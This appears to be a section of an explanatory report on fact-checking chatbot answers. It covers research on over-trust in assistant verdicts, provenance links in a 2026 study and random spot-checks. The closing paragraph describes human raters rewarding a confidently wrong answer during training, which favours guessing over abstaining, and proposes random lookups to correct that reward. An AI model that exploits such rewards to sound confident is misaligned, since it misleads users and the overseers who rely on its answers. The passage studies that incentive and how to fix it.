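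### Sending checkers to sources

A source can contradict an answer even when the answer seems likely, but how a tool presents the source matters. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, people relied too much on an assistant that displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested links from a chatbot's claims about website visits to the calculations behind them. A reader could point at a figure such as "31.3%" and see which visitors the chatbot had counted and how. In two experiments with 90 people each, some people saw these links, some saw program code and others saw no explanation. When every claim was true, people with links rated the claims as more accurate than people with no explanation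 did. When the researchers planted errors in some claims, people with links rated the false ones as less accurate than both other groups did. Greater suspicion alone would not produce both results, but the experiments measured only ratings, not whether people would have rejected a claim.

Checkers also need a rule for which claims to look up. If they look up only what surprises them, they will miss errors that resemble likely answers. In the review example, a second reading removes about 17 errors, including 7 of this kind. If a source settles each claim, looking up 30% of the remaining claims at random would also remove about 17 errors, including 13 of this kind.

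Random lookups could also correct the reward in training. With a penalty of 3 points, raters gave "Chicago" an average of +0.39 points, while a grader with the answer key gave it −2.68. If developers looked up a random 13% of answers and based those rewards on what they found, the average for "Chicago" would fall just below zero, and a model that lacked the fact would do better to abstain.
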